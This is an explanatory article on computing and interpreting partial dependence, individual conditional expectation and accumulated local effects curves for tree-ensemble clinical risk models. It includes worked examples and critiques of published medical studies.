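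Scikit-learn uses the shortcut by default for boosted trees, and for single trees and random forests that predict a quantity, but not for random forest classifiers. Two researchers could therefore fit nearly the same forest to the same mortality data, one as a classifier and the other as a regression on zeros and ones, and get different curves. Setting scikit-learn's method to "brute" gives the exact calculation. R's randomForest always calculates the exact average over the patients supplied to it.

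SHAP values are not necessarily an independent check on these curves. Liu and colleagues point out that the common "path-dependent" version of SHAP, available in XGBoost and another boosting program, LightGBM, relies on the same approximation.

### Faster exact curves

The exact method is slow because every point on the curve requires a new prediction for every patient. With 10,000 patients, computing curves for 20 predictors at 50 values each requires 10 million predictions, and each prediction uses every tree.

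Liu and colleagues developed FastPD, which gives exactly the same average with less computation. For each leaf, it counts the patients who meet the leaf's conditions, ignoring any splits on the chosen predictor. In the invented cohort, 40% of all patients take no statin and 60% take one. The low-pressure leaves have a risk of 0.50 without a statin and 0.20 with one, so the weighted average is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32, which is correct whichever predictor the tree splits on first.

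FastPD stores these counts, so it doesn't have to go through the patients again for each new value. Liu and colleagues proved that its estimates approach the model's true partial dependence as the number of patients grows. However, its running time and memory use can increase exponentially with tree depth, so it suits shallow boosted trees better than fully grown forests.

Woodelf++ saves further time by handling each path through a tree separately. It rewrites the model's average prediction as a sum of terms that depend on which predictors are set to a chosen value and which keep the patients' recorded values. Setting a single predictor to its chosen value then gives the partial dependence. Wettenstein and colleagues timed it on 472,432 card payments with 397 predictors, using a boosted model of 100 trees up to six levels deep.

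| Task | scikit-learn, exact | FastPD | Woodelf++ | scikit-learn, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors, 5 values each | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| All predictors, 100 values each | 19 hours (estimated) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds | – |
| All pairs, 5 values each | 35 days (estimated) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds | 19.4 minutes |

Woodelf++ was about six times as fast as FastPD, which Wettenstein and colleagues had to extend for the comparison. They state in their abstract that Woodelf++ is up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn, but that figure comes from the plots for pairs of predictors and relies on the estimate of 35 days. For single predictors with five values each, Woodelf++ was about 240 times as fast as the exact method but slower than the shortcut.

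Most clinical studies are far too small for computing time to matter much. If the time grows in proportion to the numbers of patients and predictors, scikit-learn's exact method would take about two seconds for 5,000 patients and 20 predictors, with the same model and number of values. There is little reason to accept the shortcut's errors in a study of that size. For very large datasets, Liu and colleagues suggest using a random sample of perhaps 100 patients and checking that 200 give nearly the same curve.

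### The vertical scale

Programs plot partial dependence on at least three scales. The table shows the invented cohort's blood pressure curve on each of them.

| Scale | Low pressure | Normal pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Log-odds | −0.83 | −2.32 | 1.49 |
| Centred log scale in R's randomForest | −0.42 | −1.16 | 0.74 |

The probability scale is the easiest for a doctor to read, because the curve's height is an average predicted risk. Log-odds suit boosted models, which add up their trees' outputs on that scale. But an average of log-odds can't be converted back into an average risk. Converting average log-odds of −0.83 and −2.32 to probabilities gives 0.30 and 0.09, slightly below the average predicted risks of 0.32 and 0.11.

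The choice of scale also changes how strongly predictors appear to interact. The statin lowers the predicted risk by 0.30 at low pressure, twice the reduction of 0.15 at normal pressure. On the log-odds scale, it lowers the prediction by 1.39 at low pressure and 1.56 at normal pressure, so the individual curves are nearly parallel and the effect is slightly larger at normal pressure.

In scikit-learn, the shortcut always plots a classifier's raw score, which for boosted trees is the log-odds, while the exact method plots probabilities by default. For GradientBoostingClassifier, one type of boosted model, the shortcut also leaves out the model's starting value, which shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. In the invented cohort, that value would be −1.39, the log-odds of the overall death rate. A point that should be at −0.83 would appear at +0.55, and a reader who converted it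 to a probability would get 0.64 instead of 0.30.

The scale in R's randomForest is the least familiar. Liaw, in *Partial dependence plot*, the package's help page, defines it as the logarithm of the share of trees voting for one outcome, minus the average of the logarithms for all the outcomes. If p is the share voting for death and there are two outcomes, this is

log p − ½[log p + log(1 − p)] = ½ log[p/(1 − p)],

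which is half the log-odds. Friedman used half the log-odds in his boosting paper too. Someone who mistook the difference of 0.74 for ordinary log-odds would conclude that low pressure doubles the odds of death, when in this model it multiplies them by more than four.

The table applies the formula to the model's risks, but the package applies it to the trees' votes, which can be unanimous. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the code replaces a vote share of zero with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In a forest of 500 trees, a patient with one vote for death contributes −3.1 to the average, and a patient with none contributes −18.0. If 5% of patients went from one vote to none, the curve would fall by 0.75, as much as the difference between low and normal blood pressure. For a rare outcome, where many patients get no votes for death, the curve may mostly show how often the trees vote unanimously.

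The package can also plot the opposite outcome to the one the reader expects, because it shows the first category by default and R normally sorts categories alphabetically. If the outcomes are labelled "alive" and "dead", the curve shows survival, and a reader who assumes it shows death would think the statin raises the risk. Labelling them "died" and "survived" makes the curve show death. Another R package, described in RDocumentation's *pdp*, has the same default but offers a probability scale.

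When a user asked about negative values, Liaw (2010) advised in *randomForest* that only relative differences on the vertical axis are meaningful. This advice is sensible for the centred log scale, but on the probability scale the height is also meaningful if the model is well calibrated.

### What uncertainty bands leave out

Some plots have a band around the curve. Its width depends heavily on which sources of error the analyst included. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's own error from the error caused by averaging over a limited number of patients. It shows that, at each point on the curve, the variance from averaging equals the variance of the individual predictions divided by the number of patients.

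When everyone in the invented cohort is set to low pressure, 40 predictions are 0.50 and 60 are 0.20. Their variance is 0.0216, which gives a standard error of 0.015 and a 95% band from about 0.29 to 0.35. This calculation treats the model's risks as exact, but the risk of 0.50 comes from 10 deaths among 20 patients, and the risk of 0.20 for patients on a statin comes from 4 deaths among 20. Allowing for chance in those deaths raises the standard error to about 0.07 and widens the band to about 0.18 to 0.46.

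The band vanishes if a predictor doesn't interact with any others, because the individual curves are then parallel and coincide after centring, leaving no variance to plot. Even so, the model could have learned the wrong slope from too few patients.

To include the model's own uncertainty, an analyst has to refit the model on different samples of patients and compare the curves. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes confidence bands based on the variation between refitted models, though it is mainly about the further uncertainty that comes from filling in missing values, which are common in hospital records. Bands from refitted models still leave out any error that all the models share. For example, if strong regularization makes every curve too flat, the band will be narrow and in the wrong place.

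Researchers also disagree about whether to average over the training patients or over patients held back from training. Using the training patients seriously biases Gini importance. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, the bias in partial dependence was negligible, and the larger number of training patients usually mattered more. Their results often favoured cross-validation, which fits several models, computes each one's curve on the patients left out of its training, and averages the curves. Cross-validation reduced the variation due to the model, particularly for models that overfitted.

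## When a partial dependence curve misrepresents the model

A correctly computed partial dependence curve can still misrepresent the model. The average behind the curve may include patients who could not exist, cancel out opposite effects, or, at the ends of the range, rest on a handful of patients. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves are an alternative that avoids many of the impossible patients but has other weaknesses.

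### Patients who could not exist

Suppose a hospital gives a diuretic to every patient with heart failure and to nobody else. Let a be 1 for patients with heart failure and 0 for others, and let b be 1 for patients on the diuretic and 0 for others. Then a and b are always equal. Consider three models of the risk of death: 0.3 + 0.2a, 0.3 + 0.2b, and 0.3 + 0.4a − 0.2b.

All three give a risk of 0.5 to patients with heart failure and 0.3 to everyone else. They have the same AUC and the same calibration, and no number of further patients from this hospital could show which one is right. But their partial dependence curves for the diuretic are completely different. If half of the patients have heart failure, the curves are:

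| Model | No diuretic | Diuretic | The diuretic appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.2a | 0.40 | 0.40 | inert |
| 0.3 + 0.2b | 0.30 | 0.50 | damaging |
| 0.3 + 0.4a − 0.2b | 0.50 | 0.30 | protective |

Each curve correctly averages its model's predictions, but half of the predictions averaged at each point are for patients the hospital has never had, who have heart failure but take no diuretic or take a diuretic but have no heart failure. Across the three models, the heart failure curve rises by 0.20, 0 and 0.40, while the diuretic curve changes by 0, 0.20 and −0.20. The records determine only the sum of the two changes, which is 0.20 in every model.

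When two variables are exact duplicates, trees produce mixtures of the first two models. Once a tree has split on heart failure, all patients in each resulting group have the same diuretic value, so the tree cannot split on the diuretic. If 60% of a forest's trees split on heart failure and 40% on the diuretic, the forest's prediction is 0.3 + 0.12a + 0.08b. The diuretic then appears slightly harmful, and no mixture of these two models can make it appear protective.

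This happens only if a few patients break the pattern. Suppose ten of 500 patients with heart failure did not get the diuretic, and seven of them died. A tree that allows leaves of ten patients can split on heart failure and then put these ten in their own leaf, with a risk of 0.70. To compute the curve's value without the diuretic, the program applies that risk to all 500 patients with heart failure. If the hospital has another 500 patients without heart failure, the curve falls from 0.50 without the diuretic to 0.40 with it. If four of the ten had died instead of seven, it would rise from 0.35 to 0.40, so whether the drug looks protective or harmful depends on three deaths among 1,000 patients.

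Most clinical predictors are correlated rather than duplicated, but the same problem arises. Wright and colleagues describe it in their heart disease data, where older patients reached lower maximum heart rates during a stress test. The curve's average at age 70 therefore includes predictions for some 70-year-olds with heart rates that only a much younger person could reach. A high maximum heart rate is a sign of fitness, so including these patients could make old age look less dangerous than it is.

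### What trees predict where there are no patients

The prediction for these impossible patients depends on the type of model. In a linear regression, the partial dependence curve is a straight line whose slope is the predictor's coefficient, however strongly the predictors are correlated. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves this and argues that the curves mislead when correlated predictors are combined with a flexible model such as a random forest. The three models of the diuretic are all linear, so their curves match their coefficients, but that is not much use if the data cannot determine the coefficient.

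Hooker and Mentch tested forests on 100 simulated datasets, each with 200 observations of two predictors with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was the first predictor plus a little noise, and the second predictor had no effect. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the first predictor where there were observations, but on both predictors in regions without data.

When two predictors are strongly correlated and only the first affects risk, a forest can make the second appear to have a large effect, because its leaves extend into regions with no training patients. For example, suppose the correct prediction is 0.9 for a patient with a value of 0.9 for the first predictor and 0.1 for the second. No training patients are nearby, but every leaf must contain some. The leaf covering this point therefore extends either to patients with high values of both predictors, and predicts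 about 0.9, or to patients with low values of both, and predicts about 0.1. If half the trees make each prediction, the forest predicts 0.5. Raising the second predictor to 0.9 makes the patient similar to those in the training data, and the prediction rises to 0.9.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that even the shape of a useful predictor's curve can be wrong. Apley generated 200 observations in which two predictors were nearly equal and the outcome was exactly the first plus the square of the second. A tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well. But the partial dependence curve for the first predictor was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the outcome when the first predictor was low and the second was high, a combination missing from the data. The curve for the second predictor was too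 low at low values, because the tree underestimated the outcome for the opposite combination.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Partial dependence can mislead even if every combination of predictors occurs. Suppose a steroid raises the predicted risk of death from 0.10 to 0.30 in 50 patients with an infection, and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 in 50 patients without one. The average predicted risk is 0.20 with or without the steroid, so the curve is flat, although the steroid changes every patient's predicted risk by 0.20.

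The result also depends on the mix of patients. If 80 of the 100 had an infection, the curve would rise by 0.12, and if only 20 did, it would fall by 0.12. Two hospitals with different mixes of patients could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the steroid from the same model.

Gini importance can help detect this problem. A forest that had learned these risks would have split on the steroid, so the steroid would have a positive score. A flat curve for a highly ranked predictor is therefore worth investigating, although a predictor can also rank highly because the trees fitted noise.

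Plots of the individual curves reveal the cancellation, because in this example 50 curves rise and 50 fall. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots with a similar simulation of 1,000 observations. One predictor raised the outcome by 5 per unit when a second predictor was positive and lowered it by 5 per unit when the second was negative. The partial dependence curve for the fitted boosted trees was nearly flat, but the individual curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

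Goldstein and colleagues also found opposite effects in a random forest trained on real data to predict house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. On average, house age hardly affected the predicted price. When they started all the individual curves at zero and coloured them by the number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with larger houses and fall in those with smaller ones. The differences reached about 14% of the full range of prices.

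Clinical models show similar patterns. In Wright and colleagues' heart disease forest, raising resting blood pressure from 100 lowered the predicted risk for some patients and raised it for others, although above 130 the risk rose for most. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted a forest to 1,189 heart patients and plotted individual curves for ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that suggests poor blood flow to the heart. Some curves were U-shaped and others moved in only one direction, while the average curve only rose.

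### Where individual curves fail

Each individual curve moves one patient through the whole range of a predictor, so it can pass through impossible combinations just as the average does. In the third model of the diuretic, every patient's curve falls by exactly 0.20. One of the two points on each line describes a patient who does not exist, but a reader would see parallel lines and conclude that the drug protected everyone.

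Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each patient's curve as a solid line only over the values plausible for that patient. In their simulations, forests' individual curves matched the true relationship fairly well within this range but could be far from it outside. The plausible range in a simulation follows from how the data were generated, but with real patients an analyst has to estimate it from all the other predictors, which is difficult when there are many.

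Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts could be strongly misleading, because different patients would contribute to different parts of the averaged curve. If high blood pressure values were plausible only for older patients, the average would rise at those values partly because those patients were old.

Plotting only a random sample of the curves reduces the clutter that *VINE* (2019) describes, but it may leave out a small group with an unusual response. Colour can show how the curves depend on one other predictor, but an interaction among three or four predictors is much harder to see. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that curves may differ because of noise or overfitting rather than real differences between patients. This is hard to rule out for their own forest, because they did not test it on separate patients.

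### Flat ends and false thresholds

A tree gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last cut point. If the leaf for the oldest patients covers ages 80 to 95, the prediction does not change between those ages even if the death rate doubles. The forest's curve therefore flattens towards both ends of the range. Hooker and Mentch saw this flattening in simulations where the true relationship was a straight line.

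A partial dependence curve can level off because the data are sparse, and a reader can easily mistake that plateau for a biological limit. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' random forest, the average predicted risk rose slowly up to 2 mm of ST depression, then steeply, and levelled off at about 0.7 beyond 3 mm. They note that this pattern is broadly consistent with what cardiologists expect. The true risk may level off there, but a forest would show the same plateau if too few patients had severe ST depression for the trees to make further splits.

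Gaps in the data create the opposite illusion, a sudden jump. Suppose that no patient in a study had a C-reactive protein level between 30 and 60 mg/L, and that patients above the gap died more often than those below it. Programs usually place a cut point midway between the two nearest recorded values, so most of the trees that split there would cut at 45. The curve would jump at 45 as if that were a clinical threshold, although the risk could rise anywhere between 30 and 60, or gradually across the gap. Refitting the forest on other bootstrap samples would not reveal the problem, because they would all have the same gap.

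Small numbers of patients can also produce trends that make no medical sense. In Wright and colleagues' forest, the predicted risk of heart disease fell between the ages of 30 and 43 and rose most steeply between 52 and 60. They offer two explanations for the fall. The study had few patients under 40 or over 70, so the curve is unreliable at those ages. The younger participants also had more heart disease than young people in general, probably because of how the study selected them. The curves average predictions over only 54 patients, the fifth held back from training, but the sparse training data matter more because averaging over more patients would not improve predictions that the forest had learned from a few young people.

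The rise between 52 and 60 is based on more patients, but it still doesn't show that doctors should start treatment at 52. Where the curve is steepest depends on how the patients' ages are distributed, how the trees split them, and how much the forest's settings smoothed the result.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative to partial dependence, accumulated local effects, limits how far each patient's value can move. The calculation has five steps:

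1. Divide the predictor's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of patients in each.
2. For each patient in an interval, predict the risk with the predictor at the top of the interval and again at the bottom, leaving everything else as recorded, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.
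5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over all patients.

If the intervals end at z₀, z₁, …, z_K and interval k contains n_k patients, the curve at a value v in interval k(v) is

ALE(v) = Σ_{k ≤ k(v)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in k} [f(z_k, x_i) − f(z_{k−1}, x_i)] − c.

The inner sum covers the patients whose real values lie in interval k, and c is the constant from the last step.

Here is an invented example for age, with the same number of patients in each of three intervals:

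| Age | Average change in predicted risk | Running total | ALE at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | +0.02 | 0.02 | −0.043 |
| 50 to 60 | +0.05 | 0.07 | +0.007 |
| 60 to 70 | +0.03 | 0.10 | +0.037 |

The three running totals average 0.063, which is the constant to subtract. A 67-year-old contributes only to the last row, through predictions at ages 60 and 70. A fit 45-year-old with a very high heart rate contributes only to the first row, so the program never sets that patient's age to 70.

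Taking differences also removes the direct contribution of correlated predictors. In Apley's simulation, the outcome is the first predictor plus the square of the second. When the program changes the first predictor slightly for one patient, the second stays the same, so its square cancels out of the difference. The ALE curves for the fitted tree were therefore close to the true line and the true quadratic, while the partial dependence curves had been far off. If a model adds up separate effects, ALE recovers each one exactly, as partial dependence does.

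Apley also compared the two on a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from weather and time. The partial dependence curve kept rising even when it felt hotter than 40°C, while the ALE curve peaked at about 26°C and then fell. The ALE curve is far more sensible, but it doesn't necessarily describe the model better. The network may have predicted more rentals for a 40-degree hour in January, and partial dependence includes many hours like that.

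ALE needs only two predictions per patient, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve evaluated at 50 values needs 50. This advantage matters less for tree ensembles now that there are faster exact algorithms for partial dependence.

### Where accumulated local effects mislead

ALE can't avoid impossible patients when the predictor is a yes/no variable, because the only interval runs from no to yes and includes every patient. For the diuretic, the program compares each patient's predicted risk with and without the drug, as partial dependence does, and the three models again give changes of 0, +0.20 and −0.20. ALE therefore does not help with many of the diagnoses and treatments in clinical records. It also averages over opposite effects, so the curve for the steroid would still be flat.

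With a continuous predictor, wide intervals bring back some of the extrapolation, because the calculation may change a 61-year-old's age to 70. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose restricted ALE designs as one of three ways to reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Narrow intervals contain fewer patients. In a study of 400 patients with 20 intervals, each average uses only 20 patients, whereas every point of a partial dependence curve uses all 400. Heiß and colleagues found that ALE was particularly sensitive to sample size. An error in one interval also shifts the rest of the curve, because ALE adds up the averages from one interval to the next. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, list this build-up of numerical error among ALE's limitations, along with its sensitivity near sharp changes in the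 model.

A more basic weakness is that ALE mixes in what correlated predictors do locally. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two predictors, f = x₁x₂, where both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Changing x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by x₂. Among patients with a given value of x₁, the average of x₂ is ρx₁, so the average local effect is ρx₁. Accumulating these effects gives

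ALE(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1),

while the partial dependence is zero everywhere.

With a correlation of 0.8, the ALE curve is U-shaped, at −0.4 in the middle and +1.2 two standard deviations to either side. It does not show the effect of changing x₁ in any single patient, because each patient's individual curve is a straight line with a slope of x₂, rising for some patients and falling for others. The ALE curve is U-shaped because it joins the falling lines of patients with low x₁ to the rising lines of patients with high x₁.

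Apley argues that the U-shape may be more informative than a flat line, because it shows how the prediction responds to small changes in the patients who actually have each value. He also thinks the debate has little practical importance, since nobody should interpret either curve alone when the interaction is this strong. A plot of both predictors together would show the interaction. He warns against reading any ALE or partial dependence curve as what happens when one highly correlated predictor moves across its whole range while the others stay fixed. The ALE curve is safer to read in short pieces, each of which describes the patients in that part of the range.

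Drawing both curves is an easy check. For age in the heart disease forest, Wright and colleagues found only small differences between the curves, even though age was strongly correlated with other predictors. They suggest that the correlated predictors may have had similar effects without interacting much, or that the forest may not have captured the correlation properly. A difference between the curves could come from impossible patients, an interaction or too few patients per interval. Agreement is mildly reassuring for a predictor like age, but it is uninformative for a yes/no predictor because the two curves have to agree.

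### When partial dependence answers the right question

Critics of partial dependence often judge the curve by whether it recovers the process that generated the data. That is a fair test for a researcher who wants to learn about a disease. But in the simulation by Hooker and Mentch, the forest's predictions changed with the useless predictor. The error was in the forest, and the partial dependence curve showed the forest's behavior correctly.

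Partial dependence accurately describes what a model would predict for given inputs, averaged over a stated group of patients. Suppose the hospital used the third model, 0.3 + 0.4a − 0.2b, and then started giving the diuretic to patients with kidney disease who did not have heart failure. The model would predict a risk of 0.1 for these patients, lower than for any earlier patient. The partial dependence curve would have shown in advance that the diuretic lowers the model's predicted risk, which a method restricted to combinations already in the records could not have shown.

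Partial dependence uses the model's predictions for combinations of predictors absent from the data, which is useful when checking a model before using it in a new hospital, where treatments and patients may be combined differently. It also recovers the shape of a multiplicative effect when predictors are correlated, whereas accumulated local effects (ALE) are guaranteed to do so only when the predictor is independent of the others. However, relying on unseen combinations also lets someone make a model's curves look harmless by altering its predictions for patients who never occur, while leaving its predictions for real patients unchanged.

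## Calling a predictor protective or damaging

In a clinical model, a predictor is protective if the predicted risk falls as its value rises, and damaging if the predicted risk rises too. Researchers usually assign these labels by ranking the predictors by importance, drawing partial dependence curves for those at the top, and checking whether each curve slopes up or down. The labels describe the model, but readers of medical papers easily take them as advice about patients, which needs much stronger evidence.

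### Rank, plot, read the slope

Pedarzani, Fogangolo and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Patient Selection in Clinical Trials*, followed this routine with 286 patients in an intensive care unit in Ferrara, Italy, 79 of whom died. Of the five predictors in their forest, age and red cell distribution width (RDW, the variation in size of a patient's red blood cells) ranked highest on both Gini importance and a measure based on accuracy. The curve for age rose almost in a straight line, and the curve for RDW rose sharply above 16%, so both are damaging in this model. Despite its steep curve, RDW was a weak predictor on its own, with an AUC of 0.555, little better than guessing.

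*Using machine learning for mortality prediction and risk stratification* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 2,538 cancer patients taking the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab. C-reactive protein ranked first of 12 predictors. The predicted probability of death was higher with more C-reactive protein, a faster pulse and a higher white cell count, and lower with more albumin or haemoglobin.

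Some curves have no single direction. Kwak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning reveals sex-specific associations between cardiovascular risk factors*, fitted separate forests for men and women to the records of 258,279 Korean adults. They used only continuous predictors, to avoid the bias against yes/no predictors, and plotted the ten most important. The curve for body mass index was U-shaped in both sexes, and a conventional survival regression showed the same pattern. Compared with people of normal weight, underweight men had 1.64 times the rate of heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death, and obese men had 1.30 times. For women the figures were 1.37 and 1.53.

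Checking the curves against a regression is good practice because a forest and a regression fail in different ways. But both were fitted to data from the same people, with many of the same variables, so they could easily share an error that comes from the records.

The partial dependence plot is necessary because importance has no sign. *Development and validation of prediction models for stroke and myocardial infarction* (Stephan, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2025) used insurance claims from 371,006 Germans with type 2 diabetes and includes a bar chart of the ten most important predictors in each of several models. The bars for logistic regression are red if a predictor lowers the risk and blue if it raises it, but the bars for boosted trees are all grey because those models have no coefficients, and so no signs.

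A partial dependence curve could show whether a predictor is associated with higher or lower predicted risk, but calling the predictor damaging or protective on that basis can mislead. Visits to a gynaecologist were important in several of these models and looked protective in some. Stephan and colleagues think the visits identify women who look after their health, since many of the visits are for prevention, and probably do nothing themselves to prevent strokes or heart attacks.

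### A rule that fails on U-shaped curves

In *Modifiable Lifestyle Factors and Cognitive Function in Older People*, Kimura, Aso and colleagues (2019) used a fixed rule for the last step of the routine. They gave wristband sensors to 855 people aged 65 or over in Usuki, Japan, and trained a forest to predict their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test on which higher is better. For each factor, they calculated the correlation between its values and the predicted scores along its partial dependence curve. They called the factor protective if the correlation was positive and a risk factor if it was negative.

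| Factor | Correlation along the curve | Label | P-value in a linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking steps | 0.71 | Protective | < 0.001 |
| Heart rate | 0.55 | Protective | 0.14 |
| Conversation time | 0.40 | Protective | 0.40 |
| Total sleep time | −0.25 | Risk | 0.12 |

The rule works for a curve that only rises or only falls. For a U-shaped curve, the result depends on where the curve ends. Suppose the predicted risk of dementia is 0.10 at seven hours of sleep and 0.10 higher for each hour more or less. From five to nine hours, the correlation is zero. If the study also includes people who sleep ten hours, the correlation becomes +0.46 and sleep counts as damaging. If it includes people who sleep four hours instead, the correlation becomes −0.46 and sleep counts as protective.

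Two of the four real curves had this problem. Predicted scores rose with conversation up to 321 minutes a day and then fell, and the curve for sleep also reversed. Kimura and colleagues wrote that neither factor was conclusively good or bad. However, they give the turning point for sleep as 434 minutes in the abstract and 495 minutes in the figure caption, a difference of about an hour, which matters to anyone who wants to know how long to sleep.

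Correlation also measures how straight a curve is rather than how steep it is. A factor that steadily raised the predicted score by a hundredth of a point would have a correlation near 1. Reporting the size of the change, the range over which it happens, and the number of people in that range would be more informative.

Even if the slope were correct, it would not show whether sleep affects cognition or the reverse, because Kimura and colleagues measured both over the same period. They mention that long sleep may be an early symptom of dementia, in which case waking people earlier would not protect them.

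### Curves for writing guidelines

The most ambitious use of these curves is to set thresholds for treatment. In *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026) studied 517,826 hip and knee replacements in US hospital data from 2019 to 2023. Within 30 days, 6.67% of the patients had a complication, such as an infection, a blood clot or an unplanned readmission. A forest with 20 predictors had an AUC of 0.678 in the test patients.

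Joachim and colleagues argue that partial dependence suits guideline writers better than SHAP, which divides each patient's prediction among the predictors. A guideline applies one rule to many patients, so its writers need a predictor's average effect and a value at which to act, whereas a SHAP value applies to only one patient. Joachim and colleagues give the example of a patient whose operation lasted 163 minutes. Operating time had a SHAP value of −0.0011 for this patient, close to zero, but the partial dependence curve rises beyond about 120 minutes. A surgeon who saw only the SHAP value might think the long operation was no concern.

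The argument is reasonable, but the example is weak. Across 5,000 test patients, the SHAP value for operating time rose with the length of the operation (rank correlation 0.84). An operation of 163 minutes is two standard deviations longer than average, so a SHAP value near zero is surprising. The two comparison patients had operations of 64 and 75 minutes and almost the same SHAP values. These numbers may reflect something unusual about the patients, or a mistake. SHAP is also not limited to single cases, because analysts can plot SHAP values for hundreds of patients against a predictor, as Joachim and colleagues did for one of theirs.

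They also checked whether the two methods agreed on each predictor's direction, by comparing the overall slope of its partial dependence curve with the sign of the correlation between the predictor and its SHAP values. The signs matched for 18 of the 20 predictors, or 97.8% when weighted by importance. This is good evidence that the two methods describe the forest in the same way, but a false pattern in the forest would appear in both, so the agreement is not evidence that the forest is right.

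They derived two main thresholds from the curves. Predicted risk rises more steeply when hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, is below 38% before surgery, and when the operation lasts more than 120 minutes. In the abstract, they describe such thresholds as "directly translatable to institutional protocols", but in the conclusion they call them a proof of concept and not definitive cutoffs.

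The 120-minute threshold disappears in a second forest that Joachim and colleagues fitted with extra inputs for interactions. They describe the rise with operating time in that forest as nearly linear. The uncertainty bands on their curves would not show this difference between models, because the researchers resampled the patients being averaged and did not report refitting the forest. The weakness of the hematocrit threshold is that it is the same for men and women, although healthy women normally have lower values.

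In one example, they also present a patient with a hematocrit of 41.4% as an "optimization opportunity", although that value is above the threshold and equal to the cohort average.

### Scores that are not risks

The curves in the joint replacement study are far too high to be risks. Average predictions run from 0.42 to 0.56 for age and from 0.43 to 0.61 for operating time, while only 6.67% of patients had a complication. The forest's median score was 44.2%. A figure caption describes the scores as uncalibrated, but the text calls them predicted risks.

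The usual cause is rebalancing. When an outcome is rare, analysts often weight the patients so that those with and without it count equally, as in the self-injury model described earlier. Joachim and colleagues do not report doing this, but it would explain scores near one half. If they did, multiplying the odds by 0.0667/0.9333 would roughly undo it:

| Patient | Score | Approximate risk after correction |
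|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 34.2% | 3.6% |
| Median | 44.2% | 5.4% |
| 90th percentile | 59.2% | 9.4% |

The corrected risks are much more plausible for a cohort with a complication rate of 6.67%, although a proper recalibration would use the observed outcomes.

Rebalancing preserves the direction of a curve but distorts the size of the change it shows. Joachim and colleagues report that the risk rises from 45% to 58% as operations lengthen to 240 minutes, an apparent 13 extra complications per 100 operations. After the same correction, the risk rises from about 5.5% to 9.0%, or between three and four extra complications per 100. The relative increase, however, grows from 29% to about 63%. The uncorrected curve would therefore mislead a hospital deciding whether a longer operation justifies extra precautions, because it overstates the absolute increase and understates the relative one.

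When training their intensive care model, Pedarzani and colleagues oversampled the patients who died, so the heights of their curves need the same caution. A reader can compare any curve's height with the overall frequency of the outcome. If the curve never comes near that frequency, its vertical axis probably does not show risk.

### Weight loss that looks protective

Several directions in the joint replacement study make little medical sense.

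| Predictor | Values missing | Direction of the curve | Rank correlation with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss over 10% | 60.7% | Present: lower risk | −0.83 |
| Diabetes | Under 5% | More severe: lower risk | −0.41 |
| Hemoglobin A1c | 90.2% | Higher: lower risk | −0.05 |
| Functional status | Under 5% | More dependent: lower risk | +0.23 |

Losing a tenth of one's weight before surgery is normally a warning sign. Hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) measures average blood sugar over the past few months, so a high value means poorly controlled diabetes. The first three rows count as agreements in the 97.8% figure because SHAP gives the same implausible direction.

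Missing values almost certainly explain why weight loss appears protective. Only 314 of the 517,826 patients had recorded weight loss, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about three, too few to produce a rank correlation of −0.83. Joachim and colleagues kept missing values as a separate category, so the correlation must come mainly from the contrast between patients with "no" on record and patients with nothing on record. Weight loss and elective-surgery status were each missing in 60.7% of cases, which suggests that the same records lack both items, perhaps because the database collected them only in certain years. The "protective" effect of weight loss may therefore be a difference between years or hospitals.

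Some categories also appear to have had the wrong labels. Joachim and colleagues describe three representative patients. All three supposedly had diabetes, compared with 16.4% of the cohort, and two supposedly had the weight loss found in fewer than one patient in 1,000. The same two are in class I of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' (ASA) scale, which is for healthy people, despite having diabetes and high blood pressure.

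A different numbering of the categories would explain this. The published key for diabetes is 0 for none, 1 for diabetes without insulin and 2 for diabetes with insulin. If the software had instead numbered the categories alphabetically, patients on insulin would have had the lowest code. A falling curve would then mean that they had the highest risk, as a doctor would expect. This is a guess, but a table of complication rates by category would confirm or rule it out.

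Joachim and colleagues filled in the missing 90.2% of HbA1c values with the median, so nine tenths of the patients have the same value and the partial dependence curve depends on the remaining tenth. A correlation of −0.05 is too weak to support calling HbA1c protective or damaging, although with 5,000 patients it is statistically significant (P = 0.001).

They defend keeping the four predictors with the most missing values because the AUC was 0.678 with them and 0.648 without them. But a forest with all 20 predictors and default settings had an AUC of 0.649. They do not specify whether the forest without those four also had default settings. If it did, the four predictors raised the AUC by only 0.001, and the rest of the gain came from tuning.

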